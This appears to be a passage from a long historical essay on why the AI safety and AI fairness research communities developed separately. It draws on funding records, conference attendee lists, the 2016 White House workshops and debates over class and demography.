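| August 2019 | Fairness | Ford Foundation | AI Now | $0.25 million |
| 2019 | Fairness | Sloan Foundation | New York University | $2 million |
| November 2019 | Safety | Hewlett Foundation | CSET | $2 million over 2 years |

These grants come to about $109 million for safety and $32 million for fairness, but both totals include money for other work. OpenAI and CSET account for $87 million of the safety money. Most of OpenAI's work was on making AI more capable, as Open Philanthropy acknowledged, and CSET advised governments on security. Without those two, the safety total falls to about $22 million. The ethics fund also covered the news media and self-driving cars, so only part of its $27 million paid for research on fairness.

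The table also leaves out what universities and companies spent on salaries. Many fairness researchers were professors or worked for technology companies, so they depended less on philanthropists than MIRI did. Microsoft, for example, employed Kate Crawford and helped fund Data & Society. The grants therefore can't show which community had more money overall. They are more useful for showing when donors gave money and where they wanted it to go.

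### Which came first?

None of the large grants came early enough to have created the separation. Sebastian Farquhar estimated in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) that the safety community spent $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. His estimates rose to $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016, and he forecast $10.5 million for 2017.

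Farquhar tried to count money in the year researchers spent it, so Musk's $10 million barely affects his figure for 2015. He assumed that the institute's grantees spent nothing that year and 37% of their money in 2016. He also made his forecast a month before the grant to OpenAI, which provided $10 million a year, nearly as much as he expected the whole field to spend.

AI safety had some funding before 2015. MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, was one of its major donors, according to Open Philanthropy's 2015 report *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Without such donors, there might have been hardly any full-time safety researchers when the fairness community first met in Montreal, and so no separate safety community. MIRI's mathematicians probably would not have studied the fairness of loan software instead.

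The donors mostly backed people who were already doing the work, which fits the claim that money followed interests. Musk gave his $10 million after the open letter of January 2015. He said that leading AI researchers considered safety important and that he agreed with them. On the fairness side, Omidyar Network said the ethics fund's first awards were meant partly to "lend momentum to existing initiatives".

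However, the grants then gave those interests more permanent institutional support. Open Philanthropy hoped that Russell's centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about safety and consider a career in it. When Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI, its own director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage work on alignment, future policy problems and basic research. Open Philanthropy also thought it could improve OpenAI's connections with "the risk-focused AI community", such as Bostrom's institute. Similarly, on the fairness side, Ford's first grant to AI Now paid for a post dedicated to civil rights.

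These documents are the best evidence that funding helped keep the communities apart, because they show funders trying to build ties within one community. But they describe plans more than results, and a researcher with many friends in safety could still have worked with fairness researchers.

In some cases, separate funders paid for research on closely related questions. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants included one to Tom Dietterich, who wanted AI systems to recognise when they were failing in a new situation. In 2019, the Sloan Foundation paid researchers in New York to ask, among other things, whether training data reflected the context in which people would use a system. Both questions apply to a face classifier trained mostly on lighter-skinned people. A single funder might have introduced these researchers to each other, but they may have wanted such different answers that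 meeting would have made little difference.

### Neglectedness

Open Philanthropy could have funded fairness research as well. Its published reasoning suggests it put safety first because of the criteria it used to judge causes, not out of hostility to fairness work. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Karnofsky judged causes by their importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little money or attention they get) and tractability (whether useful work is possible).

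Neglectedness matters because the first money spent on a problem usually achieves the most. Suppose that every doubling of the money spent on a problem brings the same amount of further progress. The value of one more dollar is then proportional to

importance / current spending

If two problems are equally important but one receives $2 million a year and the other $20 million, an extra dollar does ten times as much good on the first. A funder who reasons this way may give nothing to the second problem while believing it is just as serious.

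Karnofsky applied this kind of reasoning to automation's possible effects on jobs and inequality. He was "tentatively" less likely to focus on them because the harm would probably develop gradually, would be less extreme than a global catastrophe and was "somewhat less neglected". He did not mention algorithmic bias, but the same reasoning could have led him to pass over it, since its harm was also less extreme and the White House was already discussing it.

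It is not clear, though, that fairness was less neglected in 2016. Philanthropists had already committed nearly $17 million to the safety grants in the table, while the first fairness grant there dates from 2017. If fairness was receiving only a tenth as much money as safety, neglectedness alone would have favoured fairness by a factor of ten. A funder that considered the two equally tractable would still have chosen safety if it thought the stakes were more than ten times higher.

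Karnofsky thought the stakes were far higher in safety than in fairness. He gave at least a 10% chance that *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He thought the possible consequences outweighed the chance that it would not arrive by then. His judgement of importance therefore probably did more than neglectedness to steer money away from fairness. Neglectedness helped explain why he wanted to fund safety when a few other donors already did.

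He also wrote that existing AI systems "currently pose few risks and do significant good". Fairness researchers would have disputed this claim, and ProPublica published its investigation of COMPAS later the same month. Open Philanthropy cared about defendants and was funding criminal justice reform in the United States at the time, but it didn't treat biased software as a main reason to work on AI.

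Karnofsky's worries about regulation may have mattered too. He thought regulating AI at that stage would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, and he feared that people paid to discuss the misuse of AI would exaggerate the danger to attract attention. These views would have made him wary of researchers who wanted governments to restrict systems already in use, as many in the fairness community did.

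None of this made fairness research ineligible for funding. Karnofsky thought that questions about surveillance and drones could be starting points for research on more distant risks, and he left room for grants on other AI issues. The previous year, Open Philanthropy had also expected research on long-term problems to overlap with research on surveillance, autonomous weapons and unemployment. Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei had reviewed that passage as scientific advisers to Open Philanthropy. Neither these examples nor Steinhardt's own list of risks included discrimination. The difference in funding seems to have come largely from the difference in threat models that already divided the researchers.

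### Did shared money produce shared work?

Some donors gave to both sides. Reid Hoffman, who put $10 million into the ethics fund, was also among the donors OpenAI named when it launched in 2015. The Hewlett Foundation gave to the ethics fund and later to CSET. But neither donor's gifts required safety and fairness researchers to work together, so organisations could share a donor without having any contact.

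The Future of Life Institute's grant round could have brought the two communities into more direct contact, because it was open to researchers in many fields. Its suggested topics included privacy, legal liability and the labour market, according to Open Philanthropy, and one winning project was about making AI systems explain their decisions to people. Discrimination was not among the suggested topics Open Philanthropy listed or Kumar's examples of winning projects. A fairness researcher could probably have proposed a suitable project on transparency, but might not have realised that the call was open to them.

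The ethics fund was meant to bring together people from different disciplines. Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, spoke of "breaking down the silos" between technical research, law, policy and the social sciences, but the fairness community already combined most of these. A project could meet this aim by joining a computer scientist with a lawyer, without involving anyone who worried about superhuman machines.

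One of the fund's first recipients, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, came closer to joining the communities. It received money to combine technical and legal work on interpretability, which both sides cared about, and Farquhar had listed it among the new centres for safety research. Stephen Cave, who ran the centre, and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh later wrote *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, and Jess Whittlestone, who co-wrote *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, worked there too. The centre had ties to both sides and produced some of the period's most direct attempts to connect them. But its main support came from the Leverhulme Trust, and it studied both present and future AI from the start, so the ethics fund probably chose the centre for its breadth and did not create that breadth.

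In February 2017, Farquhar warned that several academic safety grants would end the next year. He mentioned that the $27 million fund might partly make up for the loss, although its plans were still unclear. He seems to have thought that safety researchers might receive some of the money, which makes it less likely that people already saw the two sets of funders as rivals.

Large companies also paid people on both sides. Google employed Meredith Whittaker of AI Now and several of the researchers who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It also owned DeepMind, which Farquhar estimated had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016. Microsoft employed Crawford and Eric Horvitz, one of the organisers in Puerto Rico. *Concrete Problems* still made little use of fairness research. But companies of this size are a weak test of whether shared funding brings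 researchers together, because most of their employees never meet.

The Partnership on AI worked on both AI fairness and AI safety within one small organisation. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it in September 2016, and its members later included OpenAI and the American Civil Liberties Union. In 2019 its staff published a critical report on the risk scores used in American criminal courts and released SafeLife, a simple game world for testing whether an AI system can do its task without causing side effects. Its research director, Peter Eckersley, connected the fairness theorems with value alignment that same year.

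At least one of the few links between the two subjects came from an organisation that funded both. This modestly supports the idea that separate funding helped keep the communities apart, though sharing a workplace seems to have mattered more than sharing a donor. However, Eckersley may have taken the job because he was already interested in both subjects, and one researcher's case can't show what would have happened if more funders had set up such organisations.

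### Complaints about money, then and now

Some complaints about safety funding in these years came from people close to the safety community. The blogger Ben Hoffman objected to Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that the two organisations were really buying each other's approval, to the detriment of other safety groups. The table is consistent with his count, since the earlier Open Philanthropy grants it lists total less than $9 million.

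Open Philanthropy expected the size of its grant to OpenAI to surprise people. It argued that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that only tried to reduce the risks. The dispute over the grant was about which safety strategy deserved money, and fairness research had no part in it.

A different complaint is that work on distant risks takes resources from people whom AI harms now. Ariel Conn heard a version of this at the 2016 White House symposia, but it was mainly about attention. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh defined the divide as competition for resources such as funding, but only in 2026.

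A safety grant took money from fairness researchers only if the donor was willing to fund fairness instead. This seems unlikely for most of Open Philanthropy's money, which could also have gone to causes such as global health or scientific research. According to Open Philanthropy, even its 2019 giving to AI risk was smaller than its giving to either of those causes. Competition is more plausible for donors such as Reid Hoffman, who cared about AI's effects more broadly, but he gave to both communities.

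Later sums can also make the early safety community look richer than it was. CSET has reported total funding of more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025, over eight times the $11.6 million that the whole safety community spent from 2014 to 2016, by Farquhar's estimates. Russell's centre received another $11,955,246 in 2021, more than double its first grant, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). Funding for research on AI's social effects has grown as well. The Longterm Wiki, an online database, lists a $2 million grant to AI Now, which is more than the whole safety community spent in 2014. The grant is part of Humanity AI, through which the MacArthur Foundation and others plan to spend $500 million over five years.

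## Different cities and personal networks

Donors mostly backed people they knew or had heard of, and where people live affects who gets to know them. By one account, safety researchers were in the San Francisco Bay Area and fairness researchers were in New York and Cambridge. If that is accurate, the two communities may have stayed apart because their members rarely met.

"Cambridge" could mean the city in Massachusetts, next to Boston, that has Harvard and MIT, or the city in England that has CSER and the Leverhulme Centre. Both cities had institutions working on AI's long-term risks, so neither was home only to the fairness community.

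### How living nearby could matter

The city a newcomer moved to could draw her into one community without anyone excluding her from the other. A graduate student with a general interest in AI and society might have moved to Berkeley and rented a room in a house where two people worked on AI safety. She might have gone with them to a seminar and heard about a job there before anyone advertised it. A year later, an organiser might have invited her to a private conference because they had met. If she had moved to New York instead, she might have lived with a lawyer who studied bail decisions and ended up at the fairness conference FAT*.

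The safety community had personal and local ties. When Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, lived in the same house as its own director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky also planned to visit OpenAI about once a week, which was practical only because both organisations were in San Francisco.

If distance explains the separation, the two communities must have lived mostly in different places, and they should have mixed more in the cities they shared. Distance should also have weakened ties between members of the same community who lived far apart.

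### Where the institutions were

| Area | Safety | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | MIRI, Center for Human-Compatible AI, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy | Researchers at Berkeley and Stanford |
| Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts | Future of Life Institute | MIT Media Lab, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center |
| New York | No large institution | AI Now, Data & Society, Microsoft researchers |
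| Oxford | Future of Humanity Institute | A few university researchers |
| Cambridge, England | CSER, Leverhulme Centre | Leverhulme Centre |

The two communities were only partly separated by geography. New York was a centre of fairness research with little safety research, and the Bay Area had the largest group of safety institutions. But the Future of Life Institute, which hosted the safety community's best-known meetings, started in Massachusetts. Its president, Max Tegmark, taught at MIT, and in 2015 one of its other founders was at Harvard and another was at Boston University. Safety work also took place in England, where Nick Bostrom worked in Oxford and DeepMind was based in London.

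Fairness researchers were spread out too. The 2018 FAT* conference met in New York but drew authors from as far away as Brazil, Germany, India, Japan and New Zealand. Google employed Been Kim, who helped run the conference, and Meredith Whittaker of AI Now, but it is hard to assign to one city because it had offices in many.

Much of the contrast between New York and the Bay Area developed after the communities were already distinct, so it can at most explain why they stayed separate. In December 2014, the fairness community had only a one-day workshop in Montreal, and AI Now, OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI did not yet exist.

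### Names in common

Participant lists are a rough way to check who met whom. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) gives short biographies of 77 people at its Puerto Rico meeting, and its *Participants & Attendees* (2017) does the same for 149 at Asilomar. On the fairness side, the FAT* 2018 programme on FAccT's website names 92 people who spoke, chaired a session or co-wrote a paper. A separate page of organisers and reviewers on the same site adds another 42, for a total of 134.

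The counts below come from matching full names across these lists, with affiliations to tell apart people who share a surname, such as Wendell Wallach and Hanna Wallach:

- 46 of the 77 people in Puerto Rico (60%) were also at Asilomar.
- 2 of the 134 people connected with FAT* 2018 (1.5%) had been at either of those meetings, and both had been at both.
- Nobody who spoke, chaired a session or co-wrote a paper at FAT* 2018 was on either of the institute's lists.

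The two people in common were Ryan Calo and Adrian Weller. Calo, the law professor from Seattle, helped select FAT* papers on law and policy. Weller, a machine learning researcher in Cambridge, England, reviewed papers for the conference.

This method misses some contact. Kate Crawford and Whittaker, the two leaders of AI Now, both went to Asilomar but do not count as an overlap because neither is on the FAT* lists. The institute's list covers participants in general, while the FAT* pages leave out most of the audience, which FAccT (2018) expected to exceed 450. A safety researcher who only listened would not appear on them. On the other hand, some co-authors on the programme may never have travelled to New York.

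Even so, the lists allow a direct test of distance, because several universities had people on both sides. This table counts everyone with a post, a visiting position or a place as a student at the university:

| University | At Asilomar, 2017 | On the FAT* 2018 lists | On both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| MIT | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Oxford | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Cambridge, England | 7 | 1 | 1 |
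| University of Washington | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Berkeley is the clearest case of the two communities working in the same place. Stuart Russell and five others from the university were at Asilomar, and Deirdre Mulligan, Joshua Kroll and four others were on the FAT* lists. Kroll and Michael Tschantz had both presented work at the Montreal workshop in 2014, and by 2018 Tschantz worked at another research institute in Berkeley. MIRI was also in Berkeley. At Stanford, Sharad Goel reviewed for FAT*, and Jacob Steinhardt went to both of the Future of Life Institute's meetings.

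Massachusetts has a similar example. Latanya Sweeney of Harvard opened FAT* 2018 with a keynote called "Saving Humanity", and in her abstract she asked, "Is humanity itself at risk". She worried that unelected technology designers were setting the rules that everyone else lived by. Tegmark, whose institute was concerned with risks to humanity, worked in the same city, but Sweeney had not been on either of the institute's lists.

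These numbers are small, and two people from a large university can easily fail to meet. They also cover only attendance at a few events, and people may have met elsewhere, such as at a seminar or over lunch. Shazeda Ahmed recalled meeting safety researchers during her years at Berkeley. But if distance had been the main obstacle, Berkeley should have produced several people active in both communities. The only two people on both sets of lists worked in Seattle and in Cambridge, England.

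### The White House workshops of 2016

In 2016 the US government held one workshop on AI safety and another on AI's social effects, in different cities. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, announced a series of four workshops that May. Inside Privacy's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (2016) gives their dates and titles:

| Date | City | Topic | Speakers included |
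|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | Calo, Crawford, Mulligan, Oren Etzioni |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good | Tom Dietterich, Eric Horvitz, Hanna Wallach |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Safety and control | Dietterich, Manuela Veloso |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic effects in the near term | Crawford, Whittaker |

The Pittsburgh workshop was mostly about a different kind of safety from the one the AI safety community worked on, although the workshop titles alone might suggest that the White House had separated that community from the fairness community. Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gave the example of a self-driving car in a highway construction zone on a rainy night. The organisers wanted AI researchers to work with assurance engineers, who check whether a system is safe enough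 to use.

William Scherlis, a specialist in software engineering, organised the workshop. The 17 invited experts came from organisations such as Google, Uber, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and a maker of car parts, according to *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (Spice, 2016). Some had links to the safety community. Dietterich had attended the Puerto Rico conference, and Veloso would attend the one at Asilomar. But the workshop's description does not mention extinction or machines smarter than people.

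The New York workshop was the "AI Now" symposium that Crawford and Whittaker chaired, and it matched the fairness community much more closely. The AI Now Institute reports that 100 experts met privately during the day before a public evening session. GeekWire quoted a speaker who warned that AI could have discriminatory effects "whether they're intended or unintended".

The organisers seem to have adopted a division that already existed. The two communities had been meeting separately for well over a year, and Felten knew the fairness researchers because he had presented work with Kroll in Montreal. The White House also relied on local hosts with their own specialities. In Seattle, for example, the University of Washington's law school and its Tech Policy Lab, which Calo co-directed, hosted the workshop on law (Tech Policy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016)). New York University's Information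 Law Institute co-hosted the one on social effects.

The White House also treated the subjects as related. Felten's announcement, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, listed jobs, safety and regulation together as challenges. The government's report that October put "Fairness, Safety, and Governance" under a single chapter heading (Wright and Hager, 2016).

Some speakers also crossed between topics. Dietterich spoke at both the Washington and the Pittsburgh workshops. After the Washington workshop, he told the Future of Life Institute that police data are biased because police patrol only where they expect to find criminals. *The White House Considers the Future of AI* (Conn, 2016) includes his comment alongside Hanna Wallach's complaint that computer scientists and social scientists often talk past each other. Readers interested in existential risk could therefore read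 about fairness problems on a safety organisation's website.

Audiences may have separated themselves more than the organisers separated them. *Upcoming workshops on future of AI* (2016), a notice on the EA Forum, announced all four workshops but suggested that effective altruists might find the Pittsburgh one "particularly relevant". All four were to be streamed online, so a reader in Berkeley could have watched the New York evening session as easily as the one in Pittsburgh.

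The two sides also took different things from the series. In *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), MIRI welcomed the government's recommendation to invest in research on AI's longer-term capabilities. AI Now's account describes all four workshops as about the near term. The White House held the workshops on safety and social effects nine days and several hundred kilometres apart, which probably made it a little easier for each community to ignore the other but did not cause their separation.

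### Social circles that spanned several cities

The safety community's own institutions were thousands of kilometres apart, yet the Asilomar biographies show that people moved between them or belonged to several at once:

- Paul Christiano was finishing a doctorate at Berkeley, was a research associate at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and was about to join OpenAI in San Francisco.
- Daniel Dewey had left the Oxford institute to run Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety research.
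- Jan Leike worked at DeepMind in London and was also a research associate in Oxford.
- Andrew Critch worked at MIRI and was a visiting researcher at Russell's centre in Berkeley.
- Jaan Tallinn had co-founded both the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts and CSER in England, and gave money to MIRI and the Oxford institute.

Safety researchers in Oxford had closer ties to safety researchers in Berkeley than many fairness researchers in Berkeley did. The separation was mostly social rather than geographic. Someone who knew Bostrom, Tallinn or Christiano could find a job or a spare room in several cities. People outside this network could spend years a short walk from MIRI without hearing about its work.

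Separate personal networks explain the split only if there is an independent reason why those networks stayed closed. Otherwise, the explanation comes close to saying that the communities were separate because their members did not know each other. The best-documented reason is that people attended meetings by invitation. According to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on LessWrong, the Puerto Rico meeting "was not made public until it was over". Nobody could have applied to attend, so a fairness researcher could have got in only if the organisers had thought of them. The guest list, according to the same post, included many names familiar to LessWrong readers. Most of those guests met again two years later.

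An invitation could also bring in someone from another city. Crawford worked in New York but went to Asilomar because somebody invited her. A few such invitations might have connected the two communities more than moving an institute across the country would have, though one weekend rarely leads to a joint project.

Some organisers deliberately tried to mix researchers from different groups. The Hastings Center's *Control and Responsible Innovation* describes workshops that brought together researchers on value alignment and on machine ethics, which means building machines that can take moral considerations into account. Its contents list includes a section on "Silo-busting". However, three of its named contributors (Russell, Bart Selman and Wendell Wallach) had been at both of the Future of Life Institute's meetings, so they had probably already met. Machine ethics is also a different subject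 from bias in software that companies and courts already use.

### A network of 200 safety papers

In 2026, PhD students in social science at Columbia University tried to map the safety community's ties through its publications. In *What holds AI safety together?*, they collected 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. They linked everyone who had written a paper together, and gave each pair of authors on a paper with *n* authors a tie of strength

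1/√(n−1)

Two people who write a paper with no other coauthors get a tie of strength 1, while each pair on a ten-author paper gets a tie of strength 1/3. This keeps papers with long author lists from dominating the network.

Over 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network, often linked by people with more than one affiliation. These people made up less than 10% of all authors but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for *betweenness*, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. Both figures can be right only if at most about 300 authors ranked above that percentile, rather than the 450 or so in a full quarter. This is probably because most authors appeared on one paper and connected nobody else, so they all scored zero.

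The students also measured *assortativity*, which is near 1 if institutions mostly collaborate with others of their own type and near 0 if type makes no difference. They found 0.087, so universities, companies and non-profits collaborated across types about as often as they would by chance. This fits the Asilomar biographies, in which people moved easily between a university, a laboratory and a charity.

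The sample may overstate how united the network was. The students built the sample by hand, starting from landmark papers and following LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, the social network X and the work of prominent researchers. They then checked it against four reading lists, including one from Russell's centre. Papers found by following well-known people are likely to have well-connected authors. The sample would leave out anyone the safety community did not read, even a fairness researcher who had worked on the same problem.

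Commenters raised related objections. One estimated that papers from research fellowships and similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. Another pointed out that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone has about 5,000 citing papers. The students agreed that a larger, less selective sample would be an important check and were considering another field for comparison.

The study didn't include fairness papers as a group, so it can't show how far apart the two communities were. It also measured ties between types of institution rather than between cities, and it covers six years after 2019. Here it mainly supports the idea that a few people with several affiliations can keep a scattered community connected. Very few people like that linked the fairness and safety communities.

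### The Leverhulme Centre as a meeting place

The Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge, England, reduced both kinds of distance by bringing people with different interests into one institution. By January 2017, the philosopher Huw Price was academic director of both the centre and CSER. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran CSER, also led the new centre's work on policy and responsible innovation. Researchers on existential risk and researchers on present-day AI therefore worked in the same town and had some of the same managers.

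Weller was a fellow there, and he is the only person from either Cambridge on both the FAT* and Asilomar lists. Several of the people who tried to connect near-term and long-term research also worked there. Berkeley had more researchers on both sides but no comparable institution that gave them a reason to meet, which suggests that a shared workplace and purpose helped connect the two groups more than being in the same city.

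The centre may have attracted people who were already willing to engage with both communities. Weller, for example, had been in Puerto Rico in January 2015, before he joined it. Still, most people in Berkeley, Boston or Oxford who might have done so had no such centre, and whether they would have felt comfortable in the other community depended partly on its politics and social make-up.

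## Politics, class and demography

Critics of AI safety often point out that many of its supporters are white men with jobs or fortunes in technology. If their background explains why they overlooked harms to other people, it may also explain why they had little to do with the researchers who studied those harms. The idea combines three arguments, each with its own premises:

- **Exposure.** People notice and fear the harms that they and those close to them face. More fairness researchers than safety researchers belonged to groups that software treated badly. Each community therefore chose the harms that felt real to its members.
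- **Institutions.** Fairness researchers blamed courts, police forces and companies, and wanted to limit what these could do. Safety researchers blamed faulty designs, and wanted donors to pay for research on better ones. People who disagree about what has to change have little use for each other's work.
- **Wealth.** Safety researchers depended on technology companies and on people whom those companies had made rich. Such patrons dislike criticism of products on sale but can tolerate warnings about machines that nobody has built. Critics of existing products therefore had no place in the safety community.

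These arguments lead to different predictions. If exposure mattered most, people with similar backgrounds should have worried about similar things. If institutions mattered most, fairness researchers who preferred technical remedies should have got on well with safety researchers. If wealth mattered most, fairness researchers employed by companies should have been as reluctant as safety researchers to criticise existing products.

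### What critics wrote at the time

The journalist Dylan Matthews raised class and demography in an August 2015 Vox article about the Effective Altruism Global conference. According to NextBillion's extract from the article, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), the conference took place on Google's campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August. Matthews wrote that the "most hyped event" was a panel on AI risk with Musk, Bostrom, Russell and MIRI's Nate Soares.

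He thought the dominance of white men from the technology industry was distorting the movement's priorities. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) quotes his complaint that its ideas increasingly "reflect the class position and interests of the movement's members". He also complained that people with computer science degrees had persuaded one another that their own field of research would do the most good.

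He complained that AI was drawing effective altruists away from global poverty. In the passages that other writers quoted, he did not mention biased software or the people who studied it. Effective altruists were already having this dispute about charity among themselves. At the same conference, the blogger jefftk argued in *Why Global Poverty?* (2015) that the movement should put poverty first.

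Timnit Gebru made her best-known remark on the subject in December 2016, when she was a doctoral student at Stanford. *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (Metz, 2021) reports that she wrote on Facebook, on her first night home from the NIPS conference in Barcelona, "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world." She was worried about "groupthink, insularity and arrogance in the A.I. community". She wrote that if the field actively excluded many people, the technology would benefit a few and harm "a great many".

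She used "the A.I. community" to mean the whole field. In Barcelona she had counted only six other Black people among more than 5,500 attendees according to Metz, or 8,500 according to Simonite. At the previous year's conference, in Montreal, strangers in Google Research T-shirts had stopped her at a party to take photographs with her. One grabbed her for a hug and another kissed her cheek. Simonite describes the Facebook post as a warning to AI researchers about their field's lack of diversity.

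Gebru's post shows that she thought the safety community's central worry was misplaced, but it is not evidence that she had any dealings with that community or that she avoided it. The quoted passages mention fear of machines only to set it aside, though readers who know the thesis about the ideology behind AI safety that she later developed with the philosopher Émile Torres may take the post for an early attack on the safety community. Gebru was also not yet a fairness researcher. She did not attend FAT/ML in 2016 or 2017, and she was still mainly building AI systems when she wrote the post.

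Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo came closest to criticising safety research from within the fairness community. Crawford had co-written a paper for the 2016 FAT/ML workshop with its co-founder Solon Barocas and others, according to her list of publications. In *Nature* that October, she and Calo argued that fears about AI's future effects were "distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems" (Crawford and Calo 2016).

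They discussed the race and wealth of the people whom AI systems harmed, but not of the people who built or feared those systems. In one example, Google searches for first names common among black people were 25% more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-records checks than searches for names associated with white people. In another, rich investors had a right to an explanation of financial decisions made for them, while poor people who were refused loans often never learned why.

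### How effective altruists replied

Three replies to Matthews came from people in or close to the safety community. None of them addressed algorithmic bias, which is further evidence that the 2015 dispute was not about bias.

MIRI's researchers believed that disaster from AI was likely if nobody did anything to prevent it, and said they would turn to other projects if they came to think it very unlikely. They denied that they worked on AI because even a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighed everything else. They had named that style of reasoning "Pascal's Mugging" and considered it a mistake. When Bostrom told the conference that his listeners had a low probability of making a difference, many thought he meant that disaster was improbable. He explained afterwards that he had meant the chance that any one person would prevent it.

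MIRI's reply gave its researchers' reasons for working on AI, while Matthews had raised the question of what led them to it. A person may have a good argument for working on AI and also have come across it because all their friends were programmers. The researchers did say what would have changed their minds, and they did not include the class of the victims.

Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism conceded more in *Effective altruism is a big tent*. Matthews had heard several people at the conference call global poverty a "rounding error" compared with the danger from AI. Hutchinson and her colleague called it indefensible to dismiss the suffering of people in poverty, and wrote that effective altruists who focused on AI were a minority. They agreed that the movement could be more diverse, and mentioned that the centre employed somebody full-time to make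 it more inclusive.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote often about AI risk, used numbers instead. In Slate Star Codex's *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015), he cited a survey of 813 effective altruists:

| | Number | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Had donated to the Against Malaria Foundation | 211 | 26% |
| Had donated to MIRI | 77 | 9% |

Respondents ranked global poverty first among ten areas of concern, AI risk fifth, other existential risks seventh, and the rest of the far future last. Alexander thought this overstated the interest in AI, because websites concerned with AI risk had publicised the survey best. He also counted about 30 events on the conference programme, of which one was explicitly about AI and two more were about existential risk in general.

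He suspected that the movement only seemed obsessed with AI risk to Matthews because it treated the risk as one cause among several, while nearly everybody outside effective altruism ignored it. He estimated that donors spent about $50 billion a year on global poverty and less than $5 million on AI risk, a ratio of 10,000 to 1. Sebastian Farquhar later estimated safety spending in 2015 at $3.28 million, which is consistent with the AI risk figure.

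The ratio also affects how advice to donors sounds. Suppose someone thinks AI risk should receive a thousandth of what poverty does, or $50 million a year. While it receives only $5 million, she will tell every donor she meets to fund work on AI risk. She will sound as if she cares about nothing else, although she wants about 99.9% of the money to go to the poor.

A commenter on Alexander's post replied that Matthews had described a trend, and that a cause can be taking over a movement while its share is still small. Alexander admitted that he had only one year of survey data and could not plot a trend. It seemed to him that existential risk was falling as a share of the movement's concerns, because so many of its first members had come from LessWrong.

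### Did people fear what they were exposed to?

The survey weakens the exposure argument, a point neither Alexander nor Matthews discussed. If Matthews was right, the movement consisted largely of well-paid white men in technology. Malaria rarely threatens such people, yet almost three times as many of them had given money to fight it as had given to MIRI. Many of them evidently cared about harms they were unlikely to face, so their background alone doesn't explain why safety researchers passed over biased software.

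The argument also does not easily explain the fear of superhuman machines, since human extinction would kill everyone and no group is more exposed to it than another. Most AI researchers were shielded from everyday injustice, yet few joined the safety community. This weakens the reply a defender could make, that such people have attention to spare for remote dangers. According to Metz, the vast majority of the audience at the first lecture in Barcelona were white men. If the safety community had recruited its technical members from that audience at random, they would also have been mostly white men, even if race and gender had no influence on who joined.

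Comparing safety researchers with the general public shows little. It is more useful to compare them with other machine learning researchers and with the fairness community, but figures for both comparisons are hard to find. *Why and how to make progress on diversity and inclusion*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a community that selected for people who were young, white, male, upper middle class and "technology-focused", as well as eager to do good. The description is based partly on conversations and personal observation. It covers effective altruists in general, most of whom did not work on AI, and some safety researchers were not effective altruists.

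Nobody seems to have counted FAT* authors by race, gender or class for these years either. In a December 2020 interview with MIT Technology Review, Gebru described one important group, Microsoft's researchers in New York, who had supported FAT/ML from early on. She joined them in 2017 and remembered "a lot of vocal women", including Crawford and Hanna Wallach, but hardly any women of colour. If that group was typical, the fairness community of 2017 differed from the rest of the field more in gender than in race.

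The best evidence for the exposure argument comes from individual careers. In October 2016 Joy Buolamwini, who is Black, was trying to get a program to track her face for a class project at MIT. The program failed until she put on a white Halloween mask. She began testing commercial face software, which led to *Gender Shades*. Deborah Raji, who is also Black, was working at Clarifai, a New York start-up, in 2017 when she noticed that more than 80% of the faces in its training data were white, and that more than 70% of the white faces were male.

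Clarifai was also building a filter to detect pornography. Its engineers trained it on pictures from pornographic websites, with stock photographs as the non-pornographic examples. Nearly everyone in the stock photographs was white, unlike in the pornography, so the filter was learning to treat Black people as a sign of pornography. Metz reports that the problem was obvious to Raji but not to the rest of the company.

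Other people noticed such faults without being harmed by them. Margaret Mitchell, who is white, was working at Microsoft in 2015 on software that described pictures to blind people. The software called someone with pale skin a "person" and someone with dark skin a "Black person". She moved to Google the next year to work on such problems full-time.

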